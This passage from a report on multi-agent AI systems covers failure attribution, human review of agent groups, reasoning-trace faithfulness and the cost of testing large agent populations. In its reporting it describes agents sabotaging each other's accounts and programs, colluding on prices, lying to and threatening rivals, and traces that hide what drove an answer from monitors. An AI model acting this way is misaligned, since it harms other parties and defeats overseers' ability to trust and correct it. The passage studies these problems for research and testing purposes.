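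However, these logs are shorter. A log of medium length had 6 to 8 steps, compared with 11 to 32 in Who&When. Injected errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Even on these logs, DeFA identified the right type of error in only 41% of cases.

### Rerunning from a changed message

A log records the steps that came before a failure, but to find out whether one of them caused it, an investigator usually has to change something and run the system again. For the wrong payment, the insurer could restore its system in a sandbox to the moment just before the orchestrator handed over the claim in step 5. It could then leave the figure at $885 in one set of runs and change it to $385 in another.

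Suppose the insurer does 100 runs with the misread figure and 100 with the correct one. With the misread figure, only 60 runs end in a wrong payment, because the orchestrator sometimes looks at the receipt and notices the difference. With the correct figure, 4 runs do. The misread figure therefore raises the rate of wrong payments by an estimated 56 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. At most 4 of the 60 wrong payments would have happened anyway, so at least about 93% of them depended on the misread figure.

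The unchanged runs matter because the agents' behaviour varies. In this example, 40% of them end in a correct payment without any fix. If an investigator changed an irrelevant message and reran the claim once, the change would therefore have a 40% chance of appearing to work. If the investigator changed five irrelevant messages, testing each once, there would be a 92% chance that at least one appeared decisive (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). Even ten runs of each kind would leave a margin of error of about 33 percentage points.

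The investigator also has to change everything the mistake had already affected. If the investigator corrects the orchestrator's message to $385 but leaves $885 in the claim file, the rerun contains a contradiction that didn't exist in the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes between changing what an agent sees and changing the state of the world. Changing only the message measures the effect of the message. To measure the total effect of the misreading, the investigator has to correct the file as well or rerun from step 3.

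A restored system can behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which simulated tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue the run. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Restoring that position removed all the differences.

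None of these differences changed the final result, and the experiment doesn't show how much such errors would affect language models. Still, the differences are a good reason to compare restored runs with the original run as well as with each other. When an outside company hosts the model, exact replay may be impossible. The insurer then has to check whether unchanged reruns produce roughly the same range of results as the original system.

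Rerunning the system has so far improved attribution only modestly. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system from suspicious steps, its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The method chose those steps by reading the log, so the reruns couldn't help much when it had missed the right one.

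Testing every step would avoid this, but a log of 30 steps would need 3,000 changed runs and 100 unchanged ones. Testing a few likely candidates is usually more practical. Researchers can also use reruns to create training data, as *AgenTracer* does to train a small model that specialises in attribution.

### When no single step is decisive

Reruns can also show that a failure had more than one cause. Suppose the insurer leaves the figure at $885 but adds a line to the fraud-check agent's message saying that the agent has not checked the amount. In some reruns the orchestrator would then look at the receipt, and wrong payments might fall from 60 to 25 in 100, a drop of 35 points. Correcting the figure produced a drop of 56 points. The two drops add up to 91 points, more than the original 60, because either change would have prevented many of the same wrong payments.

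If two agents independently misread the same receipt and either error is enough to cause a wrong payment, correcting only one will not prevent it. An investigator who tested one step at a time would therefore conclude that neither error mattered. Rafi and colleagues allow for this in principle by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. But they assume that this set is small, and acknowledge that attribution may be less precise when many errors interact.

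Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. Of all the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

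Earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer, and In and colleagues conclude that this made language models look worse at attribution than they are. The researchers asked models for several attributions and ranked the steps by how often the models named them. For the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking 0.13, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' ranking. This is clearly better than chance, but far from reliable. The 56.1% probably overstates the disagreement about main causes, since one expert may have marked more minor mistakes than the others.

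In other failures, no agent made an obvious mistake. In Reid and colleagues' earlier example, a retailer was left with unsold games consoles after the inventory agent placed a large order and the pricing agent raised the price. These actions did harm only in combination, but an investigator using a benchmark that requires one decisive step would have to choose between them.

### Dividing responsibility by average contribution

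The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a result among everyone who contributed to it. For each agent, it measures how much the harm increases when that agent joins the others, and averages this over every order in which the agents could join. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here φᵢ is agent i's share and n is the number of agents. The sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in the group. v(S) is the harm that occurs when the agents in S act as they did and the others do something harmless instead.

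Suppose the retailer loses $90,000 on unsold consoles, and the loss requires both the large order and the price rise.

| Order of joining | Added by the inventory agent | Added by the pricing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory agent first | $0 | $90,000 |
| Pricing agent first | $90,000 | $0 |
| Average | $45,000 | $45,000 |

Each agent receives half, even though correcting either one would save all the money.

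The division also does not measure blame. If the retailer had instructed the pricing agent to announce large price rises in advance and the agent had failed to do so, the shares would stay the same, because the formula depends only on the harm, not on what anyone was supposed to do. Similarly, if a policyholder forges a receipt and the insurer's document-reading agent accepts it, each receives half because the wrong payment requires both, even though only the policyholder was dishonest.

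The shares also depend on who is on the list. If the loss also required the forecast of a surge in demand, and the retailer adds the forecasting agent to the list, each of the three agents gets a third. The pricing agent's share falls from a half to a third even though it did the same thing. The manager who installed the agents without connecting them isn't on the list, but may deserve most of the blame. To judge that, an investigator has to examine the instructions, the permissions and what people knew at the time.

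Calculating the shares also takes many runs. Five agents can form 32 different groups, so testing each group 100 times would take 3,200 runs. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups. Testers can reduce the work by sampling some of the orders, but they still have to decide what each agent would have done instead, and different choices can produce different shares.

### What present accuracy permits

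Current methods are useful when a wrong answer does little harm. An expert needed about 31 minutes to mark up one of the longer logs in the study by In and colleagues. A model that identifies the right step may save an investigator most of that time, while a wrong answer wastes a few minutes. In and colleagues recommend using several models from different companies, which raised the ranking score for the longer logs from 0.44 for the best single model to 0.50 for the best combination.

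Uncertain attributions can also help improve agents if someone tests the resulting changes. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written instructions for spreadsheet agents, then tested the agents on 100 new tasks. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the original system diagnosed the failures. A few wrong diagnoses do limited harm here because developers can reject a revision that makes the agents worse.

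The same accuracy is too low to assign responsibility automatically. Suppose the insurer buys its agents from several vendors and charges each one for the wrong payments DeFA attributes to its agent. If the Who&When results held here, about 55 of 200 charges would go to the wrong vendor. The insurer might also switch off a working agent and leave the faulty one running.

If the insurer wants to charge a vendor, it should treat the model's answer as a lead, have a person check the original records, and rerun the claim many times with and without the suspected mistake. Even a large difference in the results would show only that the mistake mattered. Whether the vendor should pay also depends on what the contract required the vendor's agent to do and whether the insurer gave the agent the right information.

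## Can people understand why a group of agents acted as it did?

People can partly understand why a group of agents acted as it did. Good displays help them find problems in the group's records faster, and the reasoning that agents write down helps people predict what the agents will do next. But in controlled studies, people often felt sure of wrong conclusions, and a fluent explanation can leave out what drove a decision. Organisations therefore need to test explanations before relying on them.

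### What an explanation has to supply

Suppose the fictional insurer's agents reject a claim for a water-damaged piano. The plumber's report has no date. The document-reading agent notes this in the claim file, and the fraud-check agent raises its risk score for the same reason. Each message is accurate, but the orchestrator treats the note and the score as separate grounds for doubt, so the missing date counts twice. The orchestrator recommends rejection, and a claims officer confirms it.

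A log can list all these events without explaining the rejection. An explanation also has to identify the interactions that mattered, here the two messages about the same date, and what would have changed the result, such as telling the orchestrator that the risk score already reflected the missing date. It should also show whether the problem is likely to recur, perhaps with every claim that lacks a detail two agents look for. A search for the decisive step might point to the orchestrator without revealing that the missing date was counted twice.

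An engineer who wants to fix the system needs all of this and the exact messages. The claims officer has only a few minutes, so would find a short statement of what the agents relied on and what they didn't check more useful. The policyholder needs to know the main reason and how to respond, for example by asking the plumber for a dated report. "The report had no date" may be enough for the policyholder, but an officer who sees only that sentence won't notice the double counting.

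### Showing how the messages connect

Reviewers may read every agent's log and still not see how the agents reached a decision, because no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff include a plain-language summary with standard fields, such as the objective, sender, receiver, delegated task and relevant context. The insurer could add a field for the evidence behind each finding. The missing date would then appear in two handoffs, and the officer could see that both relied on the same fact.

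They also suggest a graph of how information flows between agents. If the insurer's graph included documents, two paths of arrows would lead from the plumber's report to the orchestrator. The graph is much quicker to read than a transcript, but an arrow shows only that information reached an agent, which may have ignored it.

Summaries can also explain the purpose of each part of a run. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that presents a run in three layers: the group's plans and whether they succeeded, the actions within each plan, and the raw logs. The tool also asks the agents for information that the logs lack, such as their assessments of their own progress.

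Twelve developers used the tool on one failed run of a five-agent system and plain logs on another, with 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the logs. They were more confident with the tool, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42 with the logs. Three developers examined each run in each condition. Of the failures found with the tool, 58% were reported by all three, compared with 20% of those found with the logs.

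However, Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct answers to check against, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. The developers may have agreed more because they were more accurate, or because the same summary led them all to the same conclusion.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) checked accuracy in three studies of a single agent that browses the web, with 12 participants in each study. In the first study, participants worked with the agent's usual display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

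The second study compared three new displays. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display based on the task's requirements. The final design therefore listed the requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. With this design, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

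Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Groups of agents may make this problem worse, because a run that includes a fraud check and a final audit looks careful even if the agents that did them relied on the same mistake.

### Changing the group to see what mattered

Testers can also rerun a task without one of the agents, or with a replacement. Removing an agent can be misleading, because the others may wait for its reply or take over its work. It's usually better to substitute a program that always returns a neutral message. Replacing the agent's model with one from another company instead tests whether the result depends on that particular model.

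Suppose the insurer reruns the piano claim 100 times and the agents reject it 70 times. If the insurer replaces the risk score with a neutral one, they reject it 22 times. If it keeps the original score but deletes the note about the date, they reject it 25 times, so rejection usually requires both messages. But this would also be true if the orchestrator sensibly required two independent grounds, so these runs don't show that double counting was the problem.

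To test that explanation, the insurer can keep both messages and add a note that the score already reflects the missing date. If rejections fall to about 24, the explanation has good support, but if they stay near 70, it is probably wrong. The insurer can then try 50 other claims, each missing one detail, to see whether the pattern recurs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar counterfactual experiments to check explanations of single models' behaviour.

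### Measuring coordination

Nobody can test every message in a large group, so some researchers look for statistical signs that agents act as a group. One such sign is synergy, information that several agents provide jointly but not separately. Suppose two of the insurer's agents can each subtract the excess from a payment, and each does so half the time, independently of the other. The payment is right only if exactly one of them does it. Knowing what one agent did leaves the chance that the payment is right at 50%, so an observer has to know what both did to tell whether it is right.

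Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 300 and everyone proposes 50, the total is 500. If everyone then drops to 20, the total is 200. The group can keep alternating between too high and too low unless the agents respond differently from one another.

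Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The control groups received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also had a personality, an occupation and other personal details. In the last condition, Riedl gave agents personas and told them to think about what the others might do.

One of the measures was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in that round, adjusted for an equal share of the target, and I again measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The sum measures how well the individual guesses, each taken alone, predict that next error. A positive S means the group's error contains predictive information that the separate guesses don't account for. Riedl compared the scores with those from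 shuffled data, because small samples can produce positive values by chance.

The corrected scores were above zero in all three conditions, including the control groups, whose agents showed little alignment with each other. So synergy alone doesn't mean that agents are working towards a common goal. The guesses of three agents taken together reliably helped predict the group's next error only in the condition where agents were instructed to consider the others. Agents in that condition also had the most distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

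However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need complementary roles and a shared goal.

The measure is of little use for judging any one run. Only about 3.5% of the groups had individually significant scores at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups. The score can also be negative when synergy exists, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it. This is a serious drawback for groups of similar agents. Riedl used a single game and warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thinking.

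A complete breakdown into shared, unique and joint information becomes impractical beyond about six variables, according to Riedl and Rosas (2026) in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, so researchers often study pairs or triples instead. The insurer might use such a statistic to detect that its agents coordinate differently after an update, but couldn't use it to explain why they rejected the piano claim.

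*Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026) describes a method for explaining group behavior that signals when it has no valid explanation. In 60 debates among 24 agents split into two factions, the method identified the factions with an average accuracy of 85%. In some debates the factions had already merged, and the warning signal was almost perfectly calibrated. Written explanations don't come with a warning like this. However, the debates were designed to have two factions, and agents that process insurance claims may not form any comparable structure.

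### What reasoning traces leave out

Agents' reasoning traces, or chains of thought, seem the obvious place to look for an explanation. Researchers often check these traces by adding a hint to a question, finding the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer, and seeing whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' traces acknowledged a hint, using 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The share of traces that did so ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was especially low for sycophancy hints (53.9%) and consistency hints (35.5%). An opinion from another agent can act much like a sycophancy hint, so traces from a group may fail to reveal that an agent gave way to its peers.

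Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Agents usually send each other answers without the thinking behind them, so a reviewer who reads only the messages may miss most of these acknowledgements. The rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same traces gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

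Traces can also describe a calculation that didn't produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. Models may also make a mistake in the trace and correct it only internally.

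Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer it has already settled on | Add a hint and check whether the trace mentions it |
| Writing the trace helps the model, but the words don't reflect the computation | Change or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance drops as expected |
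| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace and see whether performance drops |

They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports results for a full set of such tests. The evidence on newer models is mixed. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind also called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor, though its traces remained legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, but less of it in more powerful models.

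Traces and explanations are still useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation for the first. If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, for example, that is 5 of the 25 points of possible improvement, or 20%.

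By this measure, explanations gave between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, and the conclusion also held for reasoning traces. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. An organisation that has an outside model summarise a run should therefore also keep the agents' own explanations.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Explanations are therefore a good source of ideas about why an agent acted, but the organisation should check important explanations by experiment.

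### When the reasoning is spread over many agents

Explaining a group's action requires informative traces from several agents. If the rates Young found applied to five agents in a chain and the omissions were independent, all five traces would mention the decisive influence 59% of the time with the best model (0.899⁵ ≈ 0.59) and 1% with the worst. Even five faithful traces might not explain the piano claim, because no agent needed to know that the group was counting one fact twice.

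Interaction may also make individual explanations worse. *TriEx* (2026) compared the explanations agents gave in games such as poker with their actions and the odds. The explanations became less faithful as situations grew more complex. Rationalisation increased sharply once shared cards were on the table, but the explanations did not get steadily worse after that.

Traces can also become hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published sub-agents' reasoning from a case of misaligned behaviour, it put plain-language translations next to the original text. The translations help, but readers then have to trust them.

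Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the agents' messages and the scores from safety monitors out of any training reward, because agents could otherwise learn to hide what the monitors look for. They also suggest paraphrasing messages before delivery, which can remove many but not all hidden signals.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Some tools examine the numbers a model computes while it works, rather than its written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of a model that looked for security flaws in code. The probes were good at detecting whether the reasoning contained a particular step, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well.

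Access to the model's internal activity was more useful for experiments. When Li and colleagues suppressed the pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the pattern influenced the verdict, and reading the trace could not have provided it.

These experiments involved single models. Riedl and Rosas describe studies that use the same kind of mathematics to look for synergy between parts of one model and between agents, but the study of agents analyzed their guesses rather than their internal activity. To explain a group's decision, investigators would have to trace an influence from one model's internal activity, through a message, into another's. The insurer probably couldn't do this itself, because companies that use a vendor's model through an online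 service generally have no access to its internal activity.

### Testing whether reviewers understand

The exercise described earlier, in which reviewers reconstruct completed runs, tests understanding directly. Reid and colleagues recommend recording reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and which handoffs they missed. The insurer could also ask reviewers to predict what the agents would do with a slightly different claim. If reviewers who read the explanation predict no better than those who saw only the log, the explanation hasn't helped them understand how the group behaves.

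Reviewers also need to catch errors that give no warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed the automated checks, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and they remained highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers similarly treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

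None of these studies combined a group of agents, known errors and a realistic workload, so an organisation has to run that test itself. The insurer could add one faulty case a day to an officer's usual queue of 50. Adding many more would probably make officers look harder than usual. Over 20 working days, an officer might catch 9 of the 20 errors, or 45%. Given ample time, the same officer might catch 18 of 20 similar errors, which would suggest the workload is the main problem. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% catch rate runs from about 26% to 66%, so the insurer should combine results from several officers or months.

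Some planted errors should involve messages that are each accurate but misleading together, as in the piano claim. Otherwise the test shows only whether officers can spot a wrong figure. The insurer should also count the sound cases that officers wrongly question. To measure false confidence, it can ask officers how sure they are about each case, then check how sure they were when they missed an error.

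Reid and colleagues suggest giving people enough time and resources to establish the correct answers for past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. They also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the time spent per case, how long cases have been waiting and the share of decisions that reviewers overrule. When the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

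Systems that seem equally good can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For an insurer handling 20,000 claims a year, that would be a difference of 1,920 reviews. An insurer choosing between two groups of agents should therefore measure both how often each is right and how much human work it needs.

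## What makes large populations of agents hard to test?

Large populations of agents are hard to test because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of agents, and because some behaviour appears only in groups that are larger, longer-running or more varied than any test group. A bigger budget and well-chosen tests help with the combinations, but much less when an organisation doesn't know how many agents it takes for their behaviour to change, which models its suppliers will offer next month or whose agents its own will interact with.

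### The cost of testing combinations

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could misunderstand each other. Going from 5 agents to 100 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 4,950 and the number of trios from 10 to 161,700.

Each agent may also exist in several versions. Suppose each of the fictional insurer's five agents has three: the current one, an update and one with a cheaper model. There are then 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Each configuration needs 3,000 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, so testing them all takes 729,000 runs. At an assumed $0.50 a run, this would cost about $364,500. With ten agents, it would cost nearly $89 million.

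Software testers often run fewer tests by choosing configurations so that every pair of versions appears together at least once. The insurer's agents form 10 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, which makes 90 combinations to cover. Each configuration covers 10 of them, so the insurer needs at least nine configurations, and in practice about 11, because some overlap is unavoidable.

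| What the tests cover | Configurations | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of versions | about 11 | 33,000 | $16,500 |
| Every three versions together | about 33 | 99,000 | $49,500 |
| Every configuration | 243 | 729,000 | $364,500 |

Covering every pair of versions works well if failures come from two incompatible versions, but it can miss failures that need three. In the piano claim from the previous section, the agents counted a missing date twice. Suppose this happens only when a new document-reading agent notes missing dates, a new fraud-check agent raises its score for them, and a new orchestrator treats every warning as a separate reason for doubt. Any two of these versions will appear together in at least one of the 11 configurations, but the third agent may be an older version in that configuration. The five agents have 270 combinations of three versions, and 11 configurations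 can cover at most 110 of them, so they miss at least 59%.

These counts also leave out the number of copies of each agent, the order of the agents' messages and the contents of their memory. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* concludes that comprehensive testing is infeasible for more than a small number of agents because there are too many possible interactions.

Runs also get more expensive as groups grow. The team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 28.7 hours and wrote about 2 billion tokens, based on figures from Martin and colleagues. At Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2, $40 per million output tokens, that comes to about $80,000, excluding input. The 300 failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate below 1% would cost $24 million and take almost a year if run one after another. Carlini reports in *Building a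 C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that a project with only 16 agents cost $20,000, so 300 repetitions would cost $6 million.

### Obstacles that money alone does not remove

Some failures occur only when there are enough agents. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A service that can answer 1,000 requests a second could handle 33 agents that each send 30 requests a second, but not 34, so a test with 20 agents would not reveal the problem no matter how often it was repeated.

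Other failures take time to develop. A larger budget pays for more runs in parallel, but it doesn't shorten a process that takes six months. Testers can speed up a simulation with only software participants, but not one that depends on people. Repeating the two-week live experiment in *Agents of Chaos* 300 times in the same laboratory, one run after another, would take more than eleven years.

Agents also adapt to one another, so tests that use fixed partners are misleading. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the server's software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Testers who replaced two of the agents with fixed scripts would probably have missed much of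 this escalation, because the scripts would not have retaliated.

How these conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A supplier's model update can therefore change how a group of agents behaves even if the organisation using it changes nothing. The newer model did better, but Anthropic also found that its most capable models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

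A population that mixes agents from different suppliers changes very often. If ten suppliers each update their models every two months, the population changes about every six days, so a week-long test of the whole population is usually out of date by the time it ends.

Agents that belong to someone else are the hardest participants to test. Reid and colleagues associate population-scale failures mainly with open environments. An organisation can simulate outside agents for its own agents to interact with, but it has to guess how many there will be, what models they will use and what goals they will have. Experiments on simulated populations give some idea of how much those guesses matter.

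### Conventions and opinions in simulated populations

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how agents settle on a shared name for something. In the main experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group.

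With all four models, the whole population came to use the same letter. Groups of 200 did too. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had no measurable preference at the start. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter. By the third, they chose it at least 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories of success and failure. A test of one agent with an empty memory would have found no bias.

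Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to convert all the other agents ranged from 2% with one model (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with another. Part of this range may come from the set-up, since the agents that switched most easily remembered only three encounters. Still, an organisation that doesn't know which models are in a population can't predict how many such agents it would take to convert the rest.

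Barrie and Törnberg objected that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the expected ending. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a population following a script would not abandon its convention when a minority disagreed. Also, when they asked the models about the game, every answer described a game against a single opponent. This is a good argument that the interaction matters, but it doesn't settle whether agents with actual work to do would behave the same way.

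The experiment has little in common with a real deployment, because the agents had no tools, tasks or users and were all copies of one model. The closest parallel is probably a large group of agents that gradually adopts a common way to label files or claims. The finding most likely to carry over is that a group can acquire a preference its members lack, and the exact percentages are the least likely to.

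The same researchers later varied the population's size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They found that larger populations became more predictable, until every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. The size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. In one case, agents based on Llama preferred one word individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For two other pairs of words, large Llama populations often failed to agree, so a test with a small population would have wrongly predicted agreement.

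The starting point can matter as much as the size. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked for its own. For almost all models and topics, the probability that the agent chose the first opinion followed the formula

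P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The strength of conformity is β, and h is the model's own preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a mild preference for the first opinion, the next agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, and the group moves towards it. If 95% of the group already holds the second opinion, the next agent chooses the first only about 6% of the time, and a large group stays where it is.

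By this theory, a population of Gemma 3 agents could get stuck on the opinion they would not otherwise choose in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, making them about 41% of the total. The group kept the stubborn agents' opinion after they were removed. On a different topic, even 225 stubborn agents could not change the group permanently.

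These agents had no memory of their own and saw every other agent's opinion, so the set-up resembles a panel with visible votes more than a workplace. It still suggests that testers should start some runs with most agents already committed to a bad answer, because runs that begin with an open question may never reach the state in which the group gets stuck.

### Simulated markets and collusion

Markets are closer to what organisations plan to do with agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. The experiments summarised on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

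The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search function worked perfectly. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. A seller's agent that passed every test of honesty and accuracy could therefore lose nearly all its business to a faster rival.

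This simulation is much more realistic than the letter game because it covers a whole purchase and uses the same kind of web connections as commercial platforms. But Bansal and colleagues invented all the customers and businesses, and the businesses were mostly Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The agents also could not leave reviews or ask for refunds, whereas in an actual market, a restaurant that was quick but bad would presumably get a bad reputation.

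Selling agents may also stop competing. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where they all bought the same product at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. In standard economic theory, sellers in this game undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

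A test that only searches messages for agreements would miss this second kind of collusion. Matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs should also charge the same price when they compete fully, so testers should compare the price with the cost. If the wholesale price is $10 and everyone charges $10.05, the market is working, but if everyone charges $15, it probably isn't.

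The game is closer to a small town with a few petrol stations than to a large population. People usually find it harder to collude as the number of sellers grows. A seller that slightly undercuts the others can almost triple its profit for a round when there are three equal sellers, and increase it almost eightfold when there are eight. This incentive to undercut may do less to prevent collusion among agents, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name.

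Collusion also depends on training that customers can't see. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes results from Vending Bench Arena, a test where agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. A company that tested its sales agents with one version of a model would therefore know little about whether the next version would fix prices.

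### What developers report about large teams

The largest planned test described in detail is by Martin and colleagues, who call it a toy experiment. One agent led the team and 999 helped. Each worked in its own sandbox without internet access, and all shared a database and a store of finished work. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin and colleagues consider these layers necessary because no single defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

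They conclude that such teams can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed limits. The run is good evidence that this is possible, but we can't tell from one run how often such teams would fail. One success alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because one company controlled every agent, all the agents had the same goal, and a computer could check each proof.

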